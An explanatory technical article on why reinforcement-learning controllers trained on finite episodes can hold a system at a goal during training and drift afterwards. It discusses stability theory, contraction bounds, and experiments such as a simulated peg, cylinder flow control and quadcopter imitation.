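# Finite-horizon exploitation in learned controllers: why a policy can hold a system at a goal during training and drift away afterwards

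## What a controller is trained on, and what staying at a goal requires

A simulated robot learns by trial and error to move to a target. It reaches the target early in each training run and stays there until the run ends. When the simulation continues past that point with the same controller, the robot drifts away from the target.

Such a controller is trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions and shifts toward those that earn a higher score. Each training run has a limited length, and nothing after its last step affects the score. A controller can therefore score well by keeping the robot close to the target until the run ends, even if the robot would not stay there afterwards. Finite-horizon exploitation is a name for this outcome and does not imply that the controller intends it. Post-horizon drift is the later movement away from the target.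 Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, found such drift in a simulated peg that had learned to touch a surface, and attributed it to the finite length of the training runs.

### The parts of a control task

Suppose a controller has to hold a room at 20 °C with an electric heater. The state, x, is the set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines the system's future. Here the room temperature is enough. The action, u, is whatever the controller can set, here the heater's power. The policy, π, is the rule that turns the observed temperature into a power setting. Rudolf Kalman called this rule the control law in *The Theory of Optimal Control and the Calculus of Variations*, a lecture of October 1960, and control theorists still use the term. Once the policy controls the heater, the room and the policy form one dynamical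 system, the closed loop, in which the temperature determines the power and the power changes the temperature.

To train a policy, the designer writes a reward, a number for each step that is higher when things go well. For the heater it could be minus the distance between the temperature and 20 °C. An episode is one training run, from a start state to a cut-off, and the number of steps in it, N, is the training horizon. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode:

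R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₙ₋₁, where the last index n equals N

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The sum has no term for step N or any later step.

A policy-gradient method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates which actions did better than expected, and changes the policy's parameters (usually the weights of a neural network) to make those actions more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method in the peg experiment, also discourages large changes to the policy in any single update.

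Some episodes end early. The documentation for imitation, a library for learning from demonstrations, gives two standard examples. A MountainCar episode ends when the car reaches the top of a hill, and a CartPole episode ends when a pole balanced on a cart falls over. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes a PPO set-up for steering among obstacles that gives 10 points for reaching the goal and takes away 10 for a collision. Either event ends the episode, and so does the 150th step. Ending the episode at the goal is sensible if the task is only to arrive, but it means the score doesn't measure whether the controller could have stayed there.

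### Equilibrium and stability

In continuous time the system obeys an equation of the form dx/dt = f(x, u): the state and the action together fix how fast the state changes. Putting the policy in place of u gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). A state x* is an equilibrium of the closed loop if

f(x*, π(x*)) = 0,

that is, if the loop stays at x* when it starts there exactly. In a system that moves in steps, x(k+1) = g(x(k), u(k)), the matching condition is g(x*, π(x*)) = x*.

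Kalman used a weaker notion in his lecture, calling x* an equilibrium state if *some* control keeps the system there. By that standard, 20 °C is an equilibrium state of any room with a strong enough heater. It is an equilibrium of the closed loop only if the policy, at 20 °C, chooses the heater power that keeps the room there.

Staying at a goal also requires the equilibrium to be stable. A pencil standing on its point is at an equilibrium, but a small disturbance makes it fall. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definitions in the context of learning dynamics. An equilibrium x* is Lyapunov stable if for every tolerance η there is a starting distance r such that every trajectory that begins within r of x* stays within η of it for all t ≥ 0. It is locally asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that begins close enough converges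 to x*. It is unstable if it is not Lyapunov stable. Below, "stable equilibrium" means a locally asymptotically stable one, to which the loop returns after a small disturbance.

The practical test for a smooth system is to linearise it, replacing the closed loop near x* with its best linear approximation, and check the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. These are the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink. In continuous time, the equilibrium is stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts and unstable if any has a positive real part. If none has a positive real part but at least one has a real part of zero, the test is inconclusive. In a system that moves in steps, the eigenvalues must all have magnitude below 1 for the equilibrium to be stable. Song and colleagues write a system with a single state variable as dx/dt = a₁x + a₂u, and the stability condition becomes a₁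 + a₂π′ < 0, where π′ is the slope of the policy, the change in its action per unit change in the state.

Some invented numbers for the heater show how this can come apart from the score. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, the room loses a tenth of its temperature per hour, and the heater at full power adds 4 °C per hour. Then dT/dt = −0.1T + 4u, and holding 20 °C takes exactly half power. Let every episode start at 20.1 °C and last ten hours, and compare three policies:

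| Power setting u | Equilibrium | Eigenvalue (per hour) | Mean error, first 10 hours | Error at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.05(20 − T) | 20 °C | −0.3 | 0.03 °C | below 0.01 °C |
| 0.45 + 0.05(20 − T) | 19.33 °C | −0.3 | 0.43 °C | 0.67 °C |
| 0.5 − 0.05(20 − T) | 20 °C | +0.1 | 0.17 °C | 5.5 °C |

The last policy has the wrong sign, so it heats more when the room is too warm. Its deviations grow slowly enough that over ten hours it still beats the middle policy, which settles two thirds of a degree too low and stays there. Over 40 hours, the middle policy does much better than the last. The policy in the first row beats both, so an optimiser that searched all three would pick it. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding the best policy, because it changes the weights step by step and may stop at a policy that is merely good.

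*React to Surprises* (2025), a paper on neural controllers with built-in stability, reports that in one classic control problem, optimal and unstable policies may lie very close together in parameter space. Researchers who want stability therefore tend to make it a separate requirement. The problem in *MAD* (2025), for example, is to minimise the expected long-run loss subject to closed-loop stability.

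### Why the return cannot settle the matter

The basic argument is short.

1. The return depends only on what happens in the first N steps.
2. Two policies that produce the same first N steps from the same start states therefore get the same return.
3. Such policies can still act differently in states that the system first reaches after step N, so that one keeps the system at the goal and the other lets it leave.
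4. So the return cannot tell a policy that stays from one that leaves later.

In the heater example, suppose each ten-hour episode starts at 18 °C. Under the policy in the first row of the table, the room warms toward 20 °C and has reached 19.90 °C when the episode ends. A second policy is identical up to 19.91 °C but switches the heater to full power above that. Both policies earn exactly the same return. If the second policy keeps running, the room reaches 19.91 °C about twenty minutes after the cut-off and then heats toward 40 °C.

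*LongForcing* (2026) makes the same observation about models that generate video chunk by chunk. For a given generation method, an objective over the first H chunks cannot evaluate failures that first occur after chunk H.

The argument proves less than it may seem to, for a few reasons. Some training programs add an estimate of the reward that would have followed the cut-off, so the learner no longer optimises only the N-step sum. Start states also matter. If some heater episodes began at 21 °C, the switch would show up at once. A system that has come to complete rest by step N will stay at rest if there is no noise and the policy has no memory or clock, because the policy receives the same state again and repeats the same action. The problem is with systems that are only near the goal at step N and still moving slowly, or that would leave it after a small push.

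The argument also gives no reason to expect drift. It shows only that the return does not select against a policy that leaves the goal after step N, not that training favours one. Song and colleagues make the stronger claim that training can encourage drift, which needs a separate mechanism.

Some evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside toy cases. In *Invariant Control Strategies for Active Flow Control using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), controllers trained to calm the flow behind a cylinder performed best in the second half of the training window, and their performance declined when the simulation continued past that window. The paper suggests that the limited duration of the training simulations may be the cause.

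### What post-horizon drift is not

A controller can fail late in a run for reasons that have nothing to do with the training horizon.

Drift differs from oscillation, in which the state swings back and forth across the goal. In Song and colleagues' formula for a one-variable system that the controller samples at intervals of Δt, the deviation from equilibrium changes by a factor of λ = 1 + Δt(a₁ + a₂π′) at each step. The deviation grows in one direction if λ is above 1, and grows while changing sign at every step if λ is below −1. For example, a heater policy that reads the thermometer once an hour and cuts the power by 0.6 for each degree too warm has λ = −1.5, so each overshoot is 1.5 times the last. The state will also drift away from the goal when λ is between −1 and 1 if the equilibrium it settles to is somewhere else. Oscillation often begins within the episode, where it lowers the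 reward, and a designer can add a penalty on abrupt changes of action. Drift that starts after step N does not lower the reward.

A changed environment can also make a trained policy fail. Song and colleagues give two systems, dx/dt = −x + u and dx/dt = −x + 20u. The first is stable under any policy with slope below 1, the second only if the slope is below 0.05. A policy with slope 0.5 is stable in the first system and unstable in the second, and running longer episodes in the first would not reveal the instability. To isolate the effect of the horizon, an experimenter has to run the policy for longer on the same kind of system it was trained on. The peg experiment did this and tested altered systems separately.

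*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training interactive agents, uses "policy drift" for a different problem, in which the policy that generates the training data tends to move away from the one the update rule assumes. In post-horizon drift, the policy's weights are frozen and only the state of the system moves.

### Kalman's warning

Engineers mistook a good score for stability long before reinforcement learning. In a 1960 paper that laid the foundations of optimal control, Kalman complained that engineers "tacitly and incorrectly" assumed that a system under an optimal control law must be stable. Song and colleagues quote the passage and argue that reinforcement learning is now following a similar pattern. *Teaching MPC* (Faulwasser, Lucia and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a solution is optimal only for the mathematical problem as formulated.

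Kalman also showed when the assumption is correct. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, present the result for linear systems with a quadratic cost summed over an infinite horizon. The optimal closed loop is asymptotically stable if inputs can drive every state to the origin (controllability) and every nonzero state affects the measured output (observability).

A finite horizon removes that guarantee. *Getting Started with Model Predictive Control*, a textbook chapter, describes a two-variable system that is stable without control. Model predictive control plans the best actions for the next N steps, applies only the first, and then plans again. With N = 5 and no constraints, the optimal controller destabilises this system. The closed loop has an eigenvalue of 1.307, so some deviations grow by about 31 percent per step. The eigenvalue is 0.989 with N = 7 and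 0.664 with an infinite horizon.

The chapter states that it uses a small penalty on control effort in this example to make the controller unstable. But *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) lists cases of the same kind of instability in systems as simple as water tanks and masses on springs. Poonawala, in *Model Predictive Control*, teaches the problem to engineering students as "the finite-horizon trap". A plan can be optimal even if it leaves the system in a bad state at the end, because the objective includes no penalty beyond the last step.

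Model predictive control repeatedly applies the first move of a short plan, whereas a policy from reinforcement learning is a single rule scored over the whole episode. The textbook example shows that a controller can be optimal over N steps without being stable, but it does not model how a learned policy comes to drift. Stability is also not always needed. If the process really does stop at step N, as a batch process in a chemical plant does, the finite-horizon controller is the natural choice and, according to the chapter, stability is not a relevant property.

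## How a policy can stay near a goal that is not a stable equilibrium

Song and colleagues attribute drift to the location of the closed loop's equilibrium. Suppose the loop has only one equilibrium, away from the goal, and every trajectory converges to it. Up to step N, time spent near the goal raises the return, so training favours policies that bring the system there and hold it there. After step N, the policy keeps running and the system moves to its equilibrium. Song and colleagues suspect that this kind of drift is particular to reinforcement learning, because a large neural network is flexible enough to hold a system temporarily somewhere it would not stay.

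An equilibrium away from the goal is easy to get. In the peg task, the sideways position x obeys

0.0437 dx/dt + x = u,

so at rest x = u, and holding the peg at position 2 takes an action of 2. Suppose the policy receives only the current error, which is the goal minus x. The error is zero whenever the peg is at the goal, wherever the goal happens to be, so the policy always outputs the same action there. But the goals change at random from episode to episode and need different actions, so at most one of them can be an equilibrium. With the rule u = 9 × error and the goal at 2, for example, the peg comes to rest at 1.8. (Song and colleagues write that a simple feedback rule of this form reaches the goal with zero error. On their equation, that is true only of a goal at position 0.) Feeding the accumulated error to the policy can remove the offset, under conditions that belong to the theory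 of integral action.

A peg that rests at 1.8 gets there within a few hundredths of a second and stays, so the error lowers the return for almost the whole episode. The heater policy that settled at 19.33 °C behaved the same way. A displaced equilibrium alone produces a steady error from early on, not drift, which appears late. Drift requires the closed loop either to leave the goal slowly or to act differently late in a run than it did early on.

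### A fast approach and a slow departure

A loop with two state variables can approach the goal quickly in one of them and leave slowly in the other. As an invented example, let the error after k steps be

e(k) = 0.99ᵏ × e(0) + (1 − 0.99999ᵏ).

The first term is the approach, which halves about every 69 steps. The second is the departure. It could come from a motor that weakens as it warms up and starts every episode cold, under a policy that doesn't compensate. If training episodes last 4,000 steps, as they did for the peg, the departure looks like this:

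| Step | Slow part of the error |
|---|---|
| 4,000 (end of the episode) | 0.039 |
| 8,000 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 |
| Limit | 1 |

This loop is stable because its eigenvalues, 0.99 and 0.99999, are both below 1, but its only equilibrium is one unit away from the goal. Someone who tested the policy at twice the training length would find an error of 0.077 and could easily mistake it for noise.

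Some of this affects the return. If the error starts at 1, the approach adds about 100 to the total error over the episode and the departure adds about 79, so a learner that minimises the total can improve substantially by reducing the departure. The possible improvement shrinks as the departure gets slower. With 0.999999 in place of 0.99999, the departure adds only 8, but the system still ends up a full unit from the goal after a few million steps.

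The second state variable matters because a trajectory in a smooth continuous-time loop with only one can't reverse direction. The system could still pass slowly through the goal on its way to an equilibrium on the far side, but episodes that started beyond that equilibrium would never reach the goal and would have poor returns.

*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024), a paper on memory in the brain, reports the same structure in trained networks. To store an angle indefinitely, a network needs a ring of equilibria, one for each angle, and almost any small change to the connections destroys such a ring. In a six-neuron model of how fruit flies track their heading, random changes left between 2 and 12 isolated equilibria. A ring-shaped path remains, however, and the network's state still moves quickly onto it, then slowly along it toward one of the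 remaining equilibria.

Ságodi and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which carry numbers over from one step to the next, on two tasks that required remembering an angle. Every solution had a slow ring of this kind. The networks typically did well over the 256 steps used in training, but some that performed alike over that time had very different errors later, because they had different numbers of equilibria. They also show that the average error after time t is at most t times the highest speed on the ring. In the invented example, the highest slow speed is 0.00001 per step, so this bound is 0.04 at step 4,000, close to the true value of 0.039.

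These networks show that ordinary training over a fixed time can produce a fast approach followed by a slow departure without anyone designing it. They are not evidence about how often controllers drift, because they learned from a known right answer and did not control anything outside themselves.

### A goal that repels

The goal can also be an unstable equilibrium, as it was for the heater policy with the wrong sign. If an error starts at 0.001 and grows by 0.1 percent per step, it reaches 0.054 at step 4,000 and about 3 at step 8,000. In a real system the growth would eventually stop, for instance at another equilibrium or when a motor reaches its limit. Running the policy for twice the training length exposes the problem in this case, because the error grows 54-fold every 4,000 steps instead of increasing by a few hundredths each time.

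If the system has one state variable, a policy that makes the goal unstable gets a good return only when episodes begin very close to the goal. At the same growth rate, an error that started at 1 would reach 54 by the end of the episode, and training would not produce a policy with such a low return. A nonlinear policy could pull distant states in and push only nearby states out, but in a continuous-time loop there must then be a stable equilibrium in between. The system stops there, so the final error is small if the repelling zone is small.

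With several state variables, the controlled system can approach the goal along some directions and leave along another, like a ball that rolls down into the middle of a saddle and then off to the side. A better approach leaves a smaller error in the outgoing direction, so the system takes longer to leave.

### Memory

A policy may take in more than the system's current state, such as the accumulated error, the internal state of a recurrent network or a clock. If this extra input changes during a run, the policy can behave well up to step N and badly afterwards, even when the system is in the same state.

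The easiest case is a policy with a clock, which could switch the motors off after step 4,000 without lowering its return, just as the heater policy could go to full power above 19.91 °C. Training is unlikely to produce such a switch, because no episode rewards it. The policy is more likely to fail because an input leaves the range on which the network trained. If the peg keeps an average error of 0.01 in one direction, the accumulated error reaches 0.08 by the end of an eight-second training episode and 0.16 after sixteen seconds. If the larger value never came up in training, the network has to extrapolate.

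In the peg experiment, the policies that Song and colleagues tested for drift received the accumulated error as well as the current one. The displaced-equilibrium argument is about a policy that acts on the current error alone, so it doesn't automatically apply to them. These policies could still have an equilibrium away from the goal, for example if the network's output stops responding once the accumulated error is large. They could also fail because of unfamiliar inputs. Song and colleagues attribute the drift to the finite horizon without separating these possibilities.

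The best evidence on unfamiliar internal states comes from language models. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied models that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state. Many of these models predict well up to the length of their training sequences and much worse beyond it. In one version of Mamba-2, one such model, the spread of the values in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, where the training sequences ended. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that the models overfit to the states they reach during training and fail in states that arise only beyond the training length.

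Two of their results support this. A model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) failed on longer sequences only after a great deal of training, as one would expect if it had gradually fitted itself to a limited set of states. And when they started some training sequences from the final state of a different sequence, 500 extra training steps, about 0.1 percent of the original training, were enough for models trained on 2,000 tokens to work on sequences of 128,000. The repaired models had larger states at almost every position, so large values weren't the problem in themselves.

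The result shows that a system with memory can be in an unfamiliar internal state even in familiar surroundings. The comparison with a controller is limited, though, because a language model's state doesn't move a robot, and the model keeps receiving new text, whereas a controller near its goal receives much the same observation repeatedly.

### How quickly a contracting loop must leave

Song and colleagues use contraction to argue that the loop has only one equilibrium. A loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, give the condition for a loop dx/dt = F(x) that contracts at rate α. With the ordinary notion of distance, it is

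(x − y)ᵀ(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ −α|x − y|² for all states x and y.

The left-hand side measures whether the two states are moving apart or together. A contracting loop has exactly one equilibrium, because any two equilibria would have to move closer together, and a state at equilibrium does not move.

The same inequality limits how long the system can stay at a goal that is not the equilibrium. Let g be the goal, x* the equilibrium and d the distance between them.

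1. Put x = g and y = x* in the inequality. F(x*) is zero, so (g − x*)ᵀF(g) ≤ −αd².
2. The left-hand side can't be more negative than −d|F(g)|, because the product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths.
3. So |F(g)| ≥ αd.

The system moves through the goal at a speed of at least α times the distance from the goal to the equilibrium. If the equilibrium is far away and the contraction is strong, the system can't stay at the goal.

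*A note on norm-based Lyapunov functions via contraction analysis* (Coogan and Arcak, 2013) proves a related theorem that leads to the same bound. In a contracting loop, the speed along any trajectory falls at least as fast as e^(−αt). A system that passes the goal at speed v can therefore travel at most v/α further. It still has to cover the distance d, so v must be at least αd. The theorem also implies that, in a loop that contracts everywhere, the system cannot wait at the goal and then speed away. Error can grow near an unstable goal only because the loop does not contract there.

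The peg task gives some idea of the size of the effect. Its episodes last eight seconds and the peg can get close to the goal in under two, so suppose it stays for six. Suppose also that "staying" means remaining within a tenth of the distance between the goal and the equilibrium. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−αt) and may fall only from 1.1d to 0.9d in that time, which means that the stay can last at most

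ln(1.1/0.9)/α ≈ 0.2/α seconds.

For a six-second stay, α can be at most about 0.033 per second. With a constant action, the peg's sideways motion contracts at 1/0.0437, or about 23 per second, which is nearly 700 times faster. A memoryless policy could slow this contraction by almost cancelling the natural return, but the workable range is narrow. The slope between the position and the action would have to be at least 0.9985, and the loop stops being stable at a slope of 1.

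Memory avoids the difficulty because the state of the whole loop includes the remembered quantity. The peg can stay at the goal while a clock keeps running. Even without a clock, the accumulated error changes slowly near the goal, because the current error that drives it is small there. Memory therefore seems a more natural explanation for the late drift in the peg experiment than a memoryless loop with one distant equilibrium.

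The phrase "ordinary distance" matters because whether a system contracts depends on how distance is measured. Davydov and Bullo note that any system with a locally exponentially stable equilibrium contracts within that equilibrium's region of attraction under a suitable measure of distance. Even the loop with the slow departure contracts, at 0.00001 per step, and it leaves the goal at exactly the speed that the bound requires. A different measure of distance can loosen the bound, but not by much. If it stretches some lengths by up to 1,000 times more than others, the longest possible stay grows from 0.2/α to about 7/α, and the peg's loop would still have to contract at no more than 1.2 per second.

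The displaced-equilibrium argument therefore also requires either weak contraction or a policy with memory. Without one of these, a system with a single stable equilibrium far from the goal cannot stay at the goal for long.

### Would varied start states train the drift away?

If a policy is memoryless and the system doesn't change over time, the system behaves after reaching the state x(N) as it would in a new episode that began there. If training starts episodes from many states, including states like x(N), some scored episodes will include the drift away from the goal, which lowers their return. This may be the strongest objection to the claim that a finite horizon causes drift.

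The objection can also be stated precisely. Suppose that from every start in some set of states near the goal, the policy keeps the error below a tolerance for N steps and ends the episode back in the set. Then it does the same for the next N steps, and so on indefinitely. The system can therefore drift away only if some episodes that start in the set end outside it.

This works when the goal is unstable. In the example above, an episode that starts with an error of 0.001 has a mean error of 0.013. An episode that starts where that one ended, with an error of 0.054, has a mean error of 0.73. If such starts are common enough in training, they provide a strong training signal to change the policy.

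Varying the start works much less well against a slow departure. Suppose the slow part of the error starts at any value b between 0 and 1, and heads for 1 under one policy and for 0 at the same rate under another. After k steps it is b × 0.99999ᵏ + (1 − 0.99999ᵏ) under the first policy and b × 0.99999ᵏ under the second. The difference is 1 − 0.99999ᵏ, which averages 0.02 over an episode and doesn't depend on b, so varying the start doesn't increase it.

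The objection is also weaker when such starts are rare. If one episode in 1,000 begins at the error of 0.054, the unstable policy's mean error over all episodes rises only from 0.0134 to 0.0141. Estimates of the return are noisy, so a learner may not detect such a small difference. Training also doesn't always find the better policy when there is one. Song, Slotine and Pham (2023), in *Stable Modular Control via Contraction Theory for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a locally optimal policy can be unstable for some versions of a task even when a policy with a higher return is stable for all of them.

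The objection's premise is false for a policy with memory, because a new episode normally resets the accumulated error, the recurrent state or the clock to zero. A new episode that begins at x(N) therefore does not continue the old one. The system is in the same place, but the policy receives different inputs. The same problem arises if the reset restores anything else in the system, such as the motor's temperature. To train on a true continuation, the designer has to carry over the whole state, including the memory, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did when they started sequences from the final states of other sequences.

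Neural cellular automata are grids of cells that all follow one learned update rule. The designer trains the rule to grow a picture, always starting from a single seed cell. In the classic version, training compares the grid with the target picture after 64 to 96 steps, according to *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues, 2026). *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* reports that when such rules run for longer, some patterns die out, some never stop growing and some happen to be almost stable.

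The remedy in that article was to use end states as new start states. The training program kept a pool of 1,024 grids, drew 32 at a time, trained on them and put the results back in the pool. It replaced the worst grid in each batch with a fresh seed so that the rule would keep its ability to grow the picture. The rule then had to maintain finished pictures as well as grow new ones, and the patterns persisted. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but it supports both sides of the dispute, because suitable start states can remove drift and an ordinary training set-up may not supply them.

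A system can also recover from a disturbance but return to the wrong state. Stovold and colleagues examined a rule that grows an image of a gecko and switches it between green and blue in response to a signal. When they damaged the blue gecko, it grew back green.

### Indifference and incentive

Song and colleagues write that a displaced equilibrium encourages drift, but whether it does depends on which policies one compares. A policy that stays at the goal for N steps and then leaves gets more reward than one that goes straight to an equilibrium away from the goal, so training favours it over that alternative. But a policy that makes the goal a stable equilibrium can get at least as much reward as the one that leaves. Training therefore encourages drift only when it can't produce the stable policy, for example because the policy's inputs don't allow it or because the learner has stopped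 at a local optimum.

If the controller can learn a stable policy, that policy gets the same return as one that drifts away only after the training horizon. The later behaviour then depends on chance, on how the network extrapolates, and on any motion too slow to affect the return during training.

A policy can also have an incentive to leave the goal before the episode ends. If holding the goal takes effort, the policy can sometimes raise its return by stopping that effort in the last few steps, when the error has no time to build up. It can time this only if it has a clock or some other sign that the end is near. An experimenter could test for this incentive by retraining with a longer episode. If the policy leaves because the end is near, it should then leave correspondingly later.

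The peg's training objective contains no obvious incentive to let go early. It penalizes the error and changes in the action from one step to the next, but not the size of the action, so holding the peg still with a constant push adds no penalty.

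## Experiments that kept running after the training length

The most direct test for post-horizon drift is to freeze a trained policy and keep the simulation running after step N. Song and colleagues did this with the peg, and their experiment is the main evidence that a controller trained on reward can drift from a goal after step N.

### The peg experiment

The peg moves in two dimensions. It has to touch a surface at a chosen sideways position and press on it with a chosen force. The sideways position follows the equation given earlier. Song and colleagues model the height z in the same way, with a faster response to the vertical action u:

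0.01 dz/dt + z = u

The surface is slightly wavy. When the peg presses into it, the contact force is the depth of the dent times the stiffness of the surface. The target position, the target force, and the surface's shape and stiffness vary at random from run to run, with stiffness ranging from 1 to 31.

That range makes the task difficult because the policy has no direct measurement of the stiffness. Suppose a simple rule changes the vertical action by p for each unit of force error. With a time step of 0.002 seconds, a small deviation in height is multiplied by 1 − 0.2(1 + pK) at every step, where K is the stiffness. The loop is stable only if pK is below 9, so p must stay below 9 on the softest surface and below 0.29 on the stiffest. A policy that reacts strongly to force errors can therefore do well on soft surfaces but shake on stiff ones.

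They used PPO to train a network with three hidden layers of 32 units. The network received the current and accumulated errors in position and force. Each episode lasted 8 seconds, or 4,000 steps, about four times as long as the peg needs to reach any target. They chose this length to discourage drift, and they penalised changes in the action to discourage oscillation. They report similar results across five random seeds.

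For the test, they took the policy at every thousandth episode from 4,000 to 9,000 and ran it 8,000 times for 16 seconds, on tasks drawn from the same distribution as in training. They averaged the size of the combined position and force error over the last five steps of each run and counted the runs in which it was above 0.4. These stayed below half a percent at every checkpoint, but their share grew as training went on. Most of them oscillated, a fair number drifted, and a few sat at a large error while still drifting slightly. With a lower threshold of 0.2, the results were:

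| Training episode | Share of runs above 0.2 | Runs out of 8,000 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 5 |
| 6,000 | 0.14% | 11 |
| 9,000 | 0.85% | 68 |

A second version of PPO, with a constraint that keeps the closed loop contracting, had no runs above 0.4 at any checkpoint.

The learning curves showed little sign of the problem. Returns were steady at about −100 for ordinary PPO and −70 for the constrained version. If the return is a plain sum, −100 over 4,000 steps means an average penalty of 0.025 per step. Oscillating with an error of 0.4 for the last six seconds of an episode would add 1,200 to that run's penalty. But if only one run in 200 did this, the average penalty per run would rise from 100 to 106.

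Song and colleagues also tested the policies from episode 5,000 on altered tasks. They changed the robot's time constants and the shape of the surface by up to 50 percent, and the stiffness by up to 100 percent. Most runs of the ordinary policy became inaccurate, with force errors up to about 2.5 and position errors up to about 0.25. The constrained policy stayed about as accurate as before. In a separate test with larger networks, ordinary PPO collapsed during training once the layers had 256 units. Song and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the small share of unstable behaviour, but did not test that explanation separately.

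### What the failure counts can support

The difference between five and eleven failed runs could easily be chance, but the increase to 68 over training could not. It is much less clear how much of that increase is drift.

The average over the last five steps covers a hundredth of a second and ignores the direction of the error, so a peg that swings around its target can get the same number as one that has moved away from it. Song and colleagues describe the mix of failures but don't give separate counts. They also don't compare the same runs at 8 and 16 seconds, so the reader can't tell how many had already failed by the end of the training length, though some of the oscillation had probably begun by then.

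They never varied the training horizon either. All their policies trained on 8-second episodes, though they write that one could in theory keep lengthening the episodes until drift disappears. Besides the episode cut-off, the discount factor limited how far ahead the learner looked. At 0.99 per step and 500 steps per second, a reward one second away had less than 1 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

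Another problem with the combined error is that it adds force and position errors together. On the stiffest surface, a force error of 0.4 corresponds to a height error of only 0.013, while the peg's sideways range is 2. Even on the altered tasks, position errors reached only about 0.25, so force errors probably explain most of the runs with a combined error above 0.4. Some of the pegs counted as drifting may have moved very little but pressed too hard.

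The paper gives the share of runs above 0.4 at episode 5,000 as about 0.01 percent and wrongly equates this with 8 of the 8,000 runs, which would be 0.1 percent. The count of 8 also seems too high, because the table shows only about five runs above the lower threshold of 0.2 at that checkpoint. A single run above 0.4 would be consistent with both the 0.01 percent figure and the table.

The experiment shows that a policy with a good, steady return can fail in a small share of longer runs, and that some of these failures look like drift. It doesn't show that the 8-second horizon caused the failures. The result comes from a single simulated task, reported in a preprint, and Song and colleagues leave open how often the problem occurs in reinforcement learning.

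### Other controllers that ran for longer

The flow controllers in *Invariant Control Strategies for Active Flow Control using Graph Neural Networks* show a clearer change after the training window. They reduce the drag on a cylinder with two small jets, one of which blows while the other sucks, and they rely on 11 pressure sensors. Each training episode lasted 20 time units, a unit being the time the flow takes to travel one cylinder diameter, and the controller chose a new jet strength 80 times in that period. The trained controllers then ran for 100 units:

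| Flow | Drag coefficient |
|---|---|
| No control | 2.78 |
| Reference flow without vortices | 2.67 |
| Standard network, time 10 to 20 | 2.64 |
| Standard network, time 50 to 100 | 2.66 |

The drag rose after time 20 and levelled off around time 40. It followed the same pattern under a graph network, which treats the sensors as linked points. The loss was small, as the standard network kept about six sevenths of its improvement over the uncontrolled flow.

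According to the paper, the learner has little information about the later effects of actions near the end of an episode, so it favours actions that bring quick rewards. That would encourage it to use up a temporary benefit before the cut-off, which is different from failing to hold a goal. Training also gave the learner no experience of the consequences through episodes that started with flow a controller had already calmed, because every episode began at one of eight points in the cylinder's vortex-shedding cycle.

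Another possible explanation is that even a far-sighted controller might pass through a period of unusually low drag on the way to a steady flow. Retraining on episodes of 40 units would help decide between the two explanations, because the period of low drag should last longer only if the cut-off is responsible.

*Completion vs Optimality* (2026) varied the training horizon, though on a very different problem. Its learner decides how much effort a bricklayer puts into each year of a career in which damage accumulates. Policies were trained on 13, 20, 30 or 49 years, with ten random seeds for each length, and all then ran for the full 49 years. The most common effort schedule was practically identical at all four training lengths. The paper explains this by saying that the first policy update already commits the learner to one kind of solution, before longer training runs can make a difference.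 Nothing in this task has to stay at a goal, so the result isn't evidence against drift in the peg experiment. But unlike that experiment, this one compared several training lengths at a single test length, and it gives a reason not to assume that longer episodes always change what a learner does.

A policy can also pass one test by luck. *NFQ2.0* (2025) describes a controller that learns to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. One policy, saved after 105 episodes, did well in its only evaluation run during training, but in several additional runs it balanced the pole for a while and then let it fall. Here too, performance got worse with more training. Most policies from episodes 100 to 200 kept the pole steady, but most from after episode 200 regularly let it lean too far, dropped it or moved away from the centre of the track. The experiment doesn't link this decline to episode length.

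### Where imitating networks come to rest

Tailor and Izzo (2019), in *Learning the Optimal State-Feedback via Supervised Imitation Learning*, used the equations of a simulated quadcopter to calculate where it would come to rest, without waiting for it to get there. The quadcopter had to fly to a point in a vertical plane and hover there. They computed 200,000 optimal flights for each of two objectives, least control effort and least time, and trained networks to reproduce the optimal action in each state.

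They found the resting point by solving f(x, π(x)) = 0. The quadcopter's equations determine most of the answer. At rest, the velocities, pitch angle and pitch rate must be zero, and the thrust must equal the weight, 3.82 newtons. The only unknowns left are the horizontal and vertical position at which the network outputs that thrust and a pitch rate of zero.

With any given network, the vehicle settled at the same point wherever it started, but that point was not exactly the target for any network in this comparison. These results are for networks with 100 units per layer. The imitation error is the average error in the network's actions, in standardised units, on flights it was not trained on.

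| Hidden layers | Least effort: imitation error | Least effort: distance from target | Least time: imitation error | Least time: distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0223 | 1.2 cm | 0.0455 | 10.6 cm |
| 2 | 0.0087 | 0.2 cm | 0.0252 | 3.0 cm |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 0.3 cm | 0.0185 | 1.4 cm |
| 4 | 0.0067 | 0.6 cm | 0.0181 | 1.8 cm |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.3 cm | 0.0175 | 1.9 cm |

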